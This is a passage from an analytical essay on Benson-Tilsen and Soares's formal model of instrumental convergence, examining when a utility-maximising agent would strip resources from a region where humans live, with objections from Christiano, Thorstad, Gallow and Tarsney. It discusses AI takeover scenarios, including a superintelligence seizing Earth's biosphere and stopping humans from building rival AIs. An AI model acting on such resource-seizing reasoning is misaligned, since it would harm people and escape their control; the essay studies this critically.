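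For the Bit Universe, Benson-Tilsen and Soares close this gap with a separate argument. Let m be the number of bits in each region. If the agent is indifferent to h but cares about every other region, and at least m bits outside h start as 0, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. Suppose a strategy leaves two bits of h unburned. If there is still a 0 elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits and flip that 0. If there isn't, the agent must have burned some bit outside h to make all the flips. It could have burned one of the spare bits in h instead, and used the other to make sure the saved bit is a 1. Either way, the strategy was not optimal. One bit of h can be left unburned if the numbers don't divide evenly. With four bits in h and five 0s elsewhere, the agent can make four 1s by burning all of h, or by burning three bits of h and one of the 0s.

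This argument assumes that the agent starts with little or no energy. If it started with four units in the original example, it could fill region a immediately and would not need h. The agent therefore strips a region only if the improvements left to make elsewhere could use everything the region contains, in addition to what the agent already holds.

Tipler's argument partly holds in this model, where all sets are finite and every utility function therefore has a maximum. If resources elsewhere are abundant enough for the agent to reach that maximum, Theorem 2 does not apply, and the agent can leave h alone without losing utility. But abundance protects a region only if it lets the agent reach the maximum. An agent with a trillion units of energy will still take another from h if that would increase its utility.

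MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the case against Tipler's view needs this premise. He offers two main reasons to expect that at least some advanced AI systems will never have enough resources. First, a company whose AI was content with a solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. Second, if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, slightly more energy would probably always help it serve at least one of them slightly better. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern how companies build AI systems and what those systems come to want, so they have to come from outside the model.

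### The region where humans live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply their result to people by supposing that humans live in region h. They argue that if a superintelligent machine has no preferences about what happens to humans, anyone who expects it to leave humans alone has to give a specific reason why the resources in our region are not worth what it would take to collect them.

They find this implausible because the biosphere is rich in energy. Citing Robert Freitas, they estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and that plants and other living matter hold roughly 10^8 joules per square metre. Burning the biomass would yield as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. They also point to how easily humans have extracted a surplus from the same environment.

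The agent acts in all regions at once, so it does not have to choose between the asteroid belt and the Earth, even though space contains far more energy. It gains by also taking the Earth's resources if they exceed the resources it uses to take them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. This is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which he could easily afford but will not send unless he wants to.

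The agent might also trade with people. Mark Waser argues that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal, and the model partly supports this. Buying something from region h is a non-null action, since the agent gets a new token in return for the ones it gives up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade for as long as trade brings in more than force would. They consider it reasonable to assume that trade will bring in more only if the agent is not much more powerful than the whole human race.

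Comparative advantage does not remove an agent's incentive to take resources from a region it does not care about. Yudkowsky imagines two countries that make hot dogs and buns. One is more efficient at making both, but specialising and trading still cuts its working time from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. This shows that both countries do better with trade than without it, but not that the stronger country does better by trading with its neighbour than by taking its land. After the car was invented, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

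In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares restates the argument about the biosphere and adds two dangers that the theorems do not cover. If an AI enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. Regions in the model affect one another only through the pool, so a modeller would have to put the Sun and the Earth in the same region to represent this. Soares also argues that humans who had built one superintelligence might build a second, so the first would have a reason to stop them even if they owned nothing it could use.

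### If the agent cares a little

The energy argument is about an agent that doesn't care about humans at all. In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that such an agent would gain very little, guessing that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would also be a very small loss in the long run. Even a slight preference for or against human survival would then outweigh the value of the resources.

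The biomass figures support the claim that the gain is small. If every square metre of the planet, oceans included, held 10^8 joules, the total would be about 5 × 10^22 joules. The Sun gives off that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

Theorem 3 makes Christiano's objection precise. The theorem applies only if the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu. If utility rises in proportion to resources and the human region adds a billionth to what the agent can achieve, the theorem stops applying once the agent's concern for that region exceeds a billionth of the total. Christiano thinks this much concern is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is, by his estimate, $100 a year, and humans spend more than that on many things, including preserving the environment and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

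Soares replied that the post was only about complete indifference. He added that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he does not find this reassuring. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slight concern would help us only if it were exactly the right kind. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences, or keep their values forever as they were in the 2020s.

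The Bit Universe illustrates both positions. When h starts as 1s, a weight just over 1/2 is enough to preserve it, as Christiano's argument would suggest. When h starts as 0s, the same weight preserves none of the bits, and a weight above 1 makes the agent turn them all into 1s, regardless of what the inhabitants want. Δu measures how much the agent cares about a region, but not whether it wants what the people there want. A large Δu can keep Theorem 3 from applying and still leave those people with a powerful agent that wants to change their region against their wishes.

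Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have around a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths. He thought the most likely cause was a conflict between AI systems, in which a lead of a few days could decide which one gets most of the universe. The multi-region model has no deadlines, so it may understate the incentive to seize resources quickly.

### Thorstad's objections

In 2024 Thorstad argued that the theorems do little to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. He left this critique out of his June 2026 paper, but he mentions there that a longer version, available on request, includes an argument against Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

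One of Thorstad's complaints is that Theorems 1 and 2 assume an indifferent agent. He says everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well, but the argument that AI will seek power is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people.

This is a fair criticism of the theorems as evidence that AI is dangerous, but it has less force against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's narrower purpose. Tipler thought that even an indifferent machine would leave us alone, and Theorem 2 shows what would have to be true for him to be right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their conclusion is conditional. They say the danger could be avoided by building systems that do not maximise a utility function, or by choosing a utility function that gives the agent the right incentives in the human region.

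Thorstad then turns to Theorem 3, which does cover agents that care about humans. He thinks it is really about trade-offs. It is neither surprising nor threatening that an advanced agent would sometimes move resources out of the human region for something else, since most people and institutions make such transfers and often should. The theorem does not establish the alarming claim that the agent would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. Moral philosophers have worried for decades about trade-offs that go too far. Robert Nozick, for instance, imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that maximising total utility means giving it everything. Thorstad lists some remedies philosophers have proposed, including moral constraints on maximising, extra weight for whoever is worse off, risk aversion and limits on utility.

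These remedies would have different effects in the multi-region model. Risk aversion changes nothing, because nothing in the model happens by chance. Utility in the model is already bounded, so a new bound would help only if it were low enough to make the gains elsewhere smaller than the loss in h. Giving priority to worse-off regions works better. Suppose that in the two-region case the agent values the square root of the number of 1s in each region, so that the first few count most. With h starting as 1s and w = 0.4, the agent now burns two bits and keeps two, for a total of about 2.30. Leaving h untouched would give it 2.21, and burning all of it would give it 2. The original agent burned everything at this weight because it valued the fourth 1 in a region as much as the first. This small change in the shape of its utility leaves half of h intact, but burning half of h and burning all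 of it count equally as taking a non-null action.

The model assumes that an agent's utility depends only on the final state, so an agent with moral constraints falls outside it. So does an agent that follows another of Thorstad's suggestions and multiplies each act's utility by the estimated probability that humans would judge the act not to be catastrophic. The theorems don't apply to such agents. Whether anyone can build one that works reliably is a separate question, and Thorstad accepts that there is much more to say about it.

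Thorstad also objects that the weight on the human region comes from outside the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect it to be low. Designers would presumably want it to be high, and Thorstad thinks they could easily make it so. If it were high, the agent would use other regions to enrich ours. In the two-region case, if h starts as 0s and w = 3, the agent burns all of region a to fill h with 1s.

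In the Bit Universe this is correct, but the weight only multiplies the number of 1s, and designers would also have to make the right choice about what the 1s stand for. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that choice to go wrong because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad replies that their theorems do not support either claim. He also finds it odd to imagine an agent that is clever enough to overpower humanity but has preferences as crude as a weighted count of bits. The model cannot settle this disagreement, because each region's utility function is one of its inputs.

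## What changes when states or regions are divided more finely

The conclusions of Turner and colleagues' counting theorems can reverse when a modeller splits one end state into a million. A modeller can test the multi-region model the same way, by describing each region in more detail and checking whether the conclusions change. The result depends on whether the agent's goal stays fixed.

### Splitting states under a fixed goal

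Suppose every bit in the Bit Universe is also either red or blue, and the colour affects nothing. A region of four bits then has 6^4 = 1,296 states instead of 3^4 = 81. Each new state is an old state with a colour added to each bit.

More generally, suppose a modeller replaces the states of a region with a larger set of copies. Suppose also that an action takes all copies of one state to copies of the same next state, and that every copy gives the agent the same tokens back and has the same utility as the original.

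The new description changes nothing important, because any schedule of actions and allocations is feasible in both descriptions or in neither, and its final utility is the same in both. To prove this, suppose the agent follows the same schedule in both. At the start, the pool is the same, and each region in the new description is in a copy of its old state. If this is true at one step, the agent can make the same allocations and take the same actions in both descriptions, because the available actions depend only on the allocated tokens. The regions then return the same tokens and move to copies of the same next states, so it is also true at the next step, and so on to the end.

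The same strategies are therefore optimal, the same actions are null and the same plans are cheap lunches. The quantities u and Δu do not change either, so each theorem applies to the new description exactly when it applies to the old one. For example, if region a is 0 0 0 0 and the agent does not care about the four bits of h, it burns all four bits whether or not the model includes their colours.

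The result also holds if the agent can choose among the copies, as a robot might choose where to stop. Suppose the agent can pick the colour whenever it flips a bit, still using one unit of energy. It then has many more strategies, but each has the same utility as one it had before, so the highest utility it can achieve is unchanged.

The theorems pass this test because they concern one given utility function and compare the best results the agent can get with and without a region's resources. Repeating an entry in a list does not change the maximum. For example, changing the list 2, 4 to 2, 2, 2, 4 lowers the average from 3 to 2.5 but leaves the maximum at 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore do not need Turner's reply that the agent's encodings fix the correct list of states.

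If the agent cares about colour, the copies no longer have equal utilities, and the new description represents a different goal. The theorems apply to that goal too, with its own values of u and Δu. A modeller can safely leave out a distinction only if it affects neither what happens nor what the agent values.

### Dividing and merging regions

Regions are harder to redraw than states. A modeller can always merge two regions by treating each pair of states as a single state, each pair of actions as a single action, and the sum of the two utilities as the utility of the pair. Each merged action must also specify how the agent divides tokens between the two original regions.

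A region can be split only if its parts respond to the agent separately and its utility is the sum of theirs. Splitting can change what a token can do. For example, a model that treats a room as one region can let a single lamp light both halves at once, but if each half is its own region, the agent can allocate the lamp to only one half at a time.

Redrawing the boundaries changes what the theorems establish, even when the agent's options and utilities stay the same. Suppose again that region a is 0 1 1 1 and that the agent needs one unit of energy from the four bits of h, none of which it cares about. By Theorem 2, every optimal strategy takes something from h. Now make each bit of h its own region. Theorem 2 no longer applies to any of these regions, because the agent can always burn one of the other three bits instead.

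If region a is 0 0 0 0, dividing h into one-bit regions gives a stronger result. The agent needs every bit of h to fill all four places in a, and can fill only three if it lacks one. Theorem 2 therefore applies to each one-bit region, so every optimal strategy burns every bit of h. When h is a single region, the theorem shows only that the agent burns at least one bit.

Larger regions make the conclusion weaker. The earlier example of an agent that needs one unit of energy shows this if we add a lifeless region d that the agent also doesn't care about and that has plenty of bits to burn. Either h or d can supply the energy, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to either region on its own. If the modeller merges them, the theorem applies to the merged region, so every optimal strategy takes some non-null action there. But the agent might take everything it needs from d and never touch h.

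The size of the regions matters for the argument about humans. If "our region" means the solar system, a theorem that the agent takes something from our region could be satisfied by its mining a few asteroids. If it means one city, the theorem would be much more alarming where it applied, but it would apply less often, since the rest of the Earth could supply the same materials. If the whole universe is one region, Theorem 2 can never apply because there is nowhere else to use the resources.

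The theorems remain consistent. The agent has the same best plans in each version of these examples, and a modeller who wants to know what will happen to a city can look at what all those plans do to it. But what counts as "a non-null action in this region" depends on where the region ends.

### From one goal to most goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources. They add that an agent will refrain only if its utility function strongly discourages gathering them in the relevant region, but Theorem 3 implies that this discouragement must be strong only where the gain elsewhere is large.

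A claim about "most" goals also requires a measure over goals, which defines what share of possible utility functions has a given property, and none of the theorems includes one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow defines a measure that gives each possible world a random utility. Every world has the same expected utility, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and each world's utility is independent of the others. Bostrom's thesis also refers to a wide range of situations, but Gallow knows of no equally natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face.

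Tarsney suggests a more specific version, in which each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. One can then calculate the probability of any choice, but Tarsney leaves the calculations to future research.

One can test the effect of finer division in the multi-region model by drawing a utility for each state of each region independently from a continuous distribution. Two such draws have zero probability of being exactly equal, so an agent has zero probability of being indifferent to a region with more than one state. Theorems 1 and 2 assume this indifference, so they would apply only to goals with a total probability of zero.

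Near-indifference also becomes very rare as the number of states grows. The probability that all the utilities in a region lie within 0.01 of each other is about 2% if the region has two states, but about 1 in 10^17 if it has ten.

Theorem 3 allows an agent to care somewhat about a region h, but its condition becomes harder to meet as h is divided into more states. If a region has k states with independent uniform utilities, the expected value of Δu is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for two states, 9/11 for ten and about 0.998 for a thousand. Colouring the bits of h would therefore make the average agent seem to care more about h, although only the number of listed states would have changed. If each new state inherits the utility of the state it was split from, Δu stays the same.

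### One decision in three descriptions

A small example shows how much the share of goals can vary. Region h has two states, intact and stripped. The agent starts with no tokens, and stripping h requires no tokens and yields ten. There are ten sites outside h, and the agent can use each token to change one site or leave the token unused. All utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

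Let X be the utility of an intact h minus the utility of a stripped h. Let G be the most the agent can gain elsewhere by using the tokens. The agent strips h if G is greater than X. For any g between 0 and 1, the probability that X is greater than g is (1 − g)²/2. The share of goals that favour leaving h intact is therefore the average of (1 − G)²/2, counted as zero when G is above 1.

If the tokens were useless, G would always be 0 and this share would be 1/2. Half of all goals would still favour stripping h, because they rank a stripped h above an intact one. A share of 1/2 is therefore no evidence that the agent is drawn to resources.

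In the first description, the ten sites form one region with two states, all unchanged and all changed. For half of all goals, the agent prefers the sites unchanged. The tokens are then useless, and the agent leaves h intact for half of these goals, or 1/4 of the total. For the other half, the agent prefers the sites changed. It then leaves h intact only if it prefers h intact and this preference is stronger than the one about the sites. Each condition has probability 1/2, so this adds 1/8. The agent therefore leaves h intact for 3/8 of goals and strips it for 5/8.

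The second description also treats the sites as one region, but lists every pattern of changed and unchanged sites. There are 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, each with its own utility. The best of so many draws is very close to 1, so if C is the utility of leaving all the sites unchanged, G is very close to 1 − C. The share of goals that favour leaving h intact is then about the average of C²/2, which is 1/6, so about 0.83 favour stripping.

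The third description makes each site its own region with two states and adds up the ten utilities. The agent changes the sites where it prefers the change and leaves the others alone. Each site contributes 1/6 to G on average, so the average of G is about 1.67, while X can never exceed 1. The probability that the agent wants to change exactly k sites and still leaves h intact is

C(10, k) × 2^(k − 10) × [C(k, 0)/(k + 2)! − C(k, 1)/(k + 3)! + C(k, 2)/(k + 4)! − … ± C(k, k)/(2k + 2)!]

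where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Adding these up for k from 0 to 10 gives about 0.015, so about 0.985 of goals favour stripping.

The table also includes two variations on the third description. Its last column gives the share of goals that meet Theorem 3's condition, that G is greater than the size of X, whichever state of h the agent prefers.

| How goals treat the ten sites | Share that favours stripping h | Share covered by Theorem 3 |
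|---|---|---|
| One region, two states | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| One region, 1,024 states | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ten regions, utilities added | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Ten regions, each utility divided by ten | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Ten regions, the same preference at every site | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The two descriptions differ in what the agent can do, because the first leaves out the 1,022 patterns in which only some of the sites change. If the agent can use the tokens one at a time, the first description is factually wrong and the second corrects it.

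But the extra options raise the share only if some goals favour them. If a pattern's utility rises or falls in equal steps as more sites change, the best pattern is always to change every site or none, and the share remains 5/8 even though all 1,024 patterns are available.

The second and third descriptions offer exactly the same options, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.985 comes entirely from the assumed distribution of goals. Much of the rise is due to scale, because ten sites with utilities between 0 and 1 can together contribute up to 10 points, while h can contribute only 1. If each site's utility is divided by ten, so that the sites together can also contribute at most 1 point, the share falls to 0.65. With this scaling, dividing the sites more finely hardly changes the share. For n sites, it is 47/72 − 1/(36n), which rises only from 0.625 for one site to about 0.653 for a very large number.

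This scaling is not obviously right. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would care more about a galaxy than a planet, because the galaxy has room for more paperclips, while an agent that wants to win a particular chess game might care only about a single room. The model needs some assumption about how much the agent cares about the rest of the universe relative to h, and the number of regions the rest is divided into shouldn't determine this by accident.

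### Splitting the human region

With the same draws, the problem of the million end states also arises within h itself. Suppose the first description is changed so that there are a thousand ways to arrange an intact h, each with its own utility, and the agent can bring about any of them without using or gaining tokens. The best arrangement is then worth almost 1, and the share of goals that favour stripping falls from 5/8 to about 17%.

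With one intact state and a thousand stripped states to choose from, the share rises above 99.9%. Stripping yields the same ten tokens in both cases, and they can do the same things elsewhere. If the new states inherit the old state's utility, the share stays at 5/8.

So the regional theorems avoid the individuation problem, but the claim about most agents does not. For a fixed goal, splitting one intact state into a thousand identical ones makes no difference. But once each state has its own random utility, the modeller has to decide which states could differ in value under some goal, as in the counting theorems.

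Gallow proves that if an agent makes a single choice between two acts and its desires are random in Gallow's sense, it is as likely to prefer one act as the other. Likewise, if the agent in the example has to decide in advance to strip h and change all ten sites, that plan beats leaving everything alone for exactly half of all goals in all three descriptions. Shares above one half come only from the agent's freedom to decide how to use the tokens after looking at its own goal.

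This fits Gallow's wider conclusion that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources as such. Under most goals, tokens that the agent can use in only one way give it no additional reason to strip h.

Gallow also objects to the kind of outcome that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use. Gallow calls their decisions "small world" decisions because different acts could lead to the same world. In the multi-region model, for example, two plans can leave every region in the same final state, and the agent must then value them equally. A "grand world" description includes enough detail about the act or its effects that different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow prefers grand-world descriptions for real agents because an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources.

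Adding a record of the agent's actions, like the student's blog, to the final state also divides states more finely. This leaves the theorems unchanged if the record doesn't affect utility. If every record has its own random utility, the share of goals that favour stripping h depends on how many of the possible plans strip h.

### Is it reasonable to assume regions?

Tarsney objects that a result which depends on regions gives only limited support to a general claim about instrumental convergence. The example with ten sites shows how much the assumption restricts the goals an agent can have. Specifying an arbitrary utility function over the 1,024 patterns takes 1,024 numbers, while an additive one takes only eleven, one for the unchanged pattern and one for the effect of changing each of the ten sites.

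Tarsney's definition of a random goal excludes any distribution limited to additive utility functions. It requires that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how probable a utility function is, and that every set of utility functions with positive volume has some chance of occurring. A distribution limited to additive functions fails both requirements. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes usually produces a function that is no longer additive, and the additive functions take up no volume among all possible utility functions, just as a line takes up no volume in a room. A theorem about additive functions could therefore be true even if most goals in Tarsney's sense behaved differently.

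Dropping the regions does not produce a stable answer either. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose under every distribution that meets these conditions. The proof compares a choice that lets the agent rule out any one outcome with a choice that lets it make any one outcome more likely. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the first choice gives the remaining nine equal chances, while the second raises the chance of the selected outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/12.

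An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the last, does better by ruling out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, does better by raising the chance of the good outcome, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. So which choice is more likely depends on how common each kind of agent is.

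The same thing happens with the ten tokens if we treat the sites as one region with 1,024 patterns and keep the uniform utilities for h. Two distributions that favour no particular pattern give very different shares of goals that favour stripping h. If exactly one pattern, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the tokens are almost always worth a full point, and nearly all goals favour stripping h. If exactly one pattern is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, the sites are almost always as good as possible already, and the share is barely above one half.

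The best reply to Tarsney's complaint is that a structured class of goals may be more realistic than an arbitrary one. With 300 sites that can each be in two states, there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could store a separate value for each. Its preferences must follow from something shorter, such as a count of paperclips or a rule about which features of the world are good. Additive utility is a natural example for regions that are far apart because, under many goals, the value of what happens in one galaxy doesn't depend on how things are arranged in another.

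This reply justifies studying agents with structured goals and treating regions as a reasonable first approximation. But it doesn't justify the figure of 0.985, because that calculation draws a new preference for each site, so an agent can like paperclips at the first site and dislike them at the second, which would be odd. If the agent instead has the same preference, equally strong, at every site, the share falls to 0.73. Half of such agents prefer the sites unchanged and have no use for any of the tokens. Even with unlimited sites and tokens, the share could not exceed 3/4.

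People also partly choose the structure of an AI's goals. Thorstad objects to theorems that assume little or nothing about designers, because we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. In the example with ten tokens, a random agent has a 50% chance of stripping h even when the tokens are worthless, so that figure would come from assuming ignorance about the agent's goals, not from the resources.

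The case for convergence is stronger when resources have many uses. Suppose each site can take any of 100 forms, including its present one, and the agent ranks the forms the same way at every site. The present form is then best for only 1 in 100 goals. With enough sites and tokens, nearly all the other goals favour stripping h, and the share of all goals that favour it approaches 99.5%. This is close to what Bostrom had in mind when he wrote about matter and energy. But the figure depends on agents being able to value all 100 forms differently. If 99 of them differ only in colour and agents do not care about colour, there are effectively two forms, and the limit is again 3/4.

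## What the model must decide before something counts as a resource

A site may have 100 forms or only two, depending on which differences agents care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares let almost anything be a resource token, so a modeller must similarly decide when two tokens are interchangeable, when a region has yielded a new one, and whether the agent can care about tokens for their own sake. Each decision affects what the theorems establish.

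### How many units of energy?

The resource pool is a set, and a set can't contain the same element twice. If regions 1 and 2 both return the token e, the union of {e} and {e} is {e}, so the agent gets one token from two regions. It also gains nothing when a region returns e if it already has e in reserve.

In a Bit Universe with a single token called "energy", the agent could burn a bit in each of a thousand regions and still have only enough energy for one flip. To avoid this, the modeller must give each unit its own label, for example by naming it after the bit it came from. What a region returns depends only on its own state, the action and the tokens the agent allocates to it, so the labels it returns can't depend on which ones are already in the rest of the pool. The modeller therefore has to reserve labels for each region in advance.

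This works in the Bit Universe because each bit can be burned only once. A solar panel is harder to model. If the panel is in the same state every morning and the agent uses it in the same way, it returns the same label each time, so an agent that saved yesterday's label gains nothing today. The modeller could let the agent save up a year's output by including a count of the days in the region's state, so that each day's label is different. All sets in the model are finite, so the number of labels also limits how much the agent can hold at once.

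Fungibility is an assumption about what the units do, so the modeller has to write it into the action sets and the resource transition function. Flips must be available in A_i(R_i) whenever R_i contains at least one unit of energy, whichever unit it is, and each flip must use up exactly one unit. If e_1 allowed flips and e_2 did not, the two would not be interchangeable, even if both were labelled as energy.

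Computer scientists face the same choice with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places and turn into other tokens. In *Whole-grain Petri nets and processes*, Kock (2020) distinguishes the individual-token view, which treats tokens as distinct elements of a set, from the collective-token view, which treats them only as a quantity. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) finds the collective view a good fit for allocating resources, because tokens of the same type can all do the same things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use individual tokens, although a count would be enough for the Bit Universe.

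A modeller could replace the sets with counts. Returned tokens would then add up, and an action would be null if the region returned no more of any kind of token than it received. The proofs of all three theorems would still work, because they rely only on extra tokens carrying forward from one step to the next.

*Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) presents a general mathematical theory of which things can be turned into which others. It combines resources by addition, which suits its first example, chemistry, where quantities matter, as in 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. One of its axioms is that if x can replace y, then x together with z can replace y together with z. Fungible tokens in a set violate this axiom. The pool {e_2} can replace {e_1}, but if we add e_2 to both, the first remains {e_2}, enough for one flip, while the second becomes {e_1, e_2}, enough for two.

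Using counts also changes which actions are null. Suppose the agent allocates a unit of energy, e, to a region with two 0s, burns the first bit and flips the second. Burning yields a new unit, f, and the flip uses up one unit. The region changes in the same way whichever unit the flip used up, but the action is non-null if the modeller picks e, since the region then returns f, and null if the modeller picks f, since it then returns e. With counts, the action is null because the agent puts in one unit and gets one back. This is the better answer, because the action leaves the agent with no more energy to use elsewhere.

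### When waste heat counts as a gain

A token can also be new without being useful, and counting doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that whenever the agent halts in region i, it gets back everything it allocated there plus a token w_i, representing waste heat. No action requires this token, and it has no effect on anything. It isn't in the initial pool, and only halting in region i yields it.

Every plan has to end with HALT in every region. When the agent first halts in region i, it can't already have w_i, so it gets a token that it did not allocate there. Every possible strategy therefore includes a non-null action in every region. (Each region needs its own waste token for this to be certain. If they all yielded the same one, the agent could halt early in one region, then allocate the token to another region and get back only what it put in.)

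The conclusion of Theorem 2, that every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i, is now trivially true, even for an agent that already has everything it wants and halts immediately without burning any bits. The proof compares a good plan with strategies that take only null actions in region i, but no such strategies are left. Theorem 3 has the same problem. So does Theorem 1, because halting now counts as a free lunch.

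The example is artificial, but real machines give off heat, and some theories of resources deliberately include waste. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* counts pollution as a resource object, though one that people would naturally value negatively. Because lead, for example, is useful in batteries but toxic, the paper doesn't assign each resource a single number as its value.

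Ignoring anything that the agent can get without using something up would exclude waste heat, but it would also exclude some useful things. *A mathematical theory of resources* (2014) calls things the agent can get this way free resources and everything else costly. Energy in the Bit Universe would be free, because burning a bit requires no tokens. The modeller could change that by counting the ordered bit as used up, but sunlight, which can be very useful, would still be free if the agent could collect it without using anything up. The trouble with waste heat is that it does nothing, and this rule doesn't test for that.

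Theorem 2 doesn't need the idea of a new token. Its premise already measures usefulness by the agent's own utility, and its proof supports a better conclusion. Every optimal strategy gets more than u from the regions other than i, and u is the most the agent can get from them without taking anything from region i. So every optimal strategy must use something from region i in the others, and the agent could not have done as well with the tokens it would have had otherwise. Waste heat does not meet this condition. Theorem 1 can't be fixed this way, because it never required the resources to be useful.

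### Comparing pools by what they allow

A more general repair is to treat two pools as the same if they permit the same future actions and effects. Suppose the agent could have either pool P or pool Q, with every region in the same state in both cases. The pools are equivalent if any combination of actions the agent can take with one is also possible with the other, and the agent can allocate its tokens so that the resulting pools are also equivalent. An action in a region is then null if the agent's next pool allows nothing more than it would if the region had returned the tokens it received. Halting becomes null again, because adding waste heat to a pool doesn't allow the agent to do anything new.

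This is close to bisimulation, a standard test for whether two states of a Markov decision process are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) use this definition in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, taking it from a 2003 paper by Givan, Dean and Greig.

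The definition refers to the groups it defines, but a simple procedure finds them. The procedure starts with all the states in one group and splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the current groups. It repeats this until no group needs splitting.

A similar procedure works for pools, using the available actions instead of rewards. Suppose there are two units of energy, e_1 and e_2, and one unit of waste heat, w. The only region has a single bit, which the agent can flip but not burn. These three tokens make eight possible pools, which all start in one group.

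The empty pool and {w} do not allow a flip, while the other six do, so the pools split into groups of two and six. Of those six, four contain one unit of energy, so a flip leaves them with none. The other two contain both units, so a flip leaves enough for another. The six therefore split into four and two, and no further splits are possible. The three final groups contain the pools with no, one and two units of energy, regardless of which units they contain or whether they also contain waste heat.

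The theorems hold with the new definition in cases this simple, because the modeller could get the same result by deleting the useless tokens and counting the rest. The theorems would need new proofs for arbitrary tokens, because two equivalent pools might allow the same actions but draw later resources from different regions, and the theorems are about which region the resources come from.

Bisimulation is also very strict. If the agent could flip a single bit by using a million units of waste heat, every unit would count as a gain. Ferns and colleagues similarly note that a tiny difference in probability or reward can separate two states that are practically the same. They propose measuring the distance between states instead, so that nearby states have similar best attainable values. A modeller could use a distance between pools to ignore negligible resources, but would have to choose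 a cut-off. The distances Ferns and colleagues propose also depend on the reward function, so they measure how much a difference matters for one particular goal.

### Where the distinctions come from

The procedure can compare pools only after someone has listed the actions and decided which effects count as different. The dynamics, meaning the rules by which the world changes, can't settle this alone. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action. If one state has a positive reward, it forms its own group, and the others are grouped by their chances of reaching it. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar and form a single group, even though the transitions haven't changed. The algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) can start from any division of the states and split it only as far as the dynamics require,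 but the user has to supply the initial division.

How a model groups actions also matters. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden describe a cross-shaped world with a reward at the centre and six squares on each of its four arms. Going south from the end of the northern arm is like going north from the end of the southern arm, but bisimulation only compares actions with the same name, so no two of the 25 squares are bisimilar. If actions with different names can match, the squares fall naturally into seven groups, one for the centre and one for each distance from it.

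One resource token might flip bits only in region 1, and another only in region 2. If the regions are alike, the tokens are different when we compare actions by name, but the same when we allow the regions to swap roles. An agent that cares three times as much about region 2 has a reason to distinguish the tokens, because swapping the regions changes its utility.

Turner addressed the similar problem with states by looking at the agent's interface. An interface provides a list of actions and observations to start from, but a more detailed interface can create more kinds of resource. For example, the modeller could split the flip into two actions, one for each unit of energy, and let the region's state record which unit the agent used last. The two units would then have different effects, so they would no longer be fungible, and exchanging one for the other would count as a gain.

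Under the original definitions, dividing a region's states more finely did not affect the theorems if the agent's goal ignored the added distinctions. The repaired definition loses this advantage because it compares all the effects of a pool, including effects that nobody values.

The modeller can recover the advantage by starting from the goal and counting effects as different only if they differ in utility to the agent. For a single agent, the modeller then needs to make no further decision about what counts as different. An agent that doesn't care which unit powered the last flip can treat the units as fungible.

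What counts as a resource can vary from one agent to another. Waste heat that could warm a region is a resource for an agent that wants the region warm, but not for one that doesn't care about its temperature. A claim about convergence needs a definition of a resource that applies across many goals. The modeller could count a difference between two items if it matters to at least one goal in some class, but would then have to choose the class. If the class contains every possible goal, even a difference in serial number matters to some of them, so hardly anything is fungible.

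### Agents that care what they hold or how they got it

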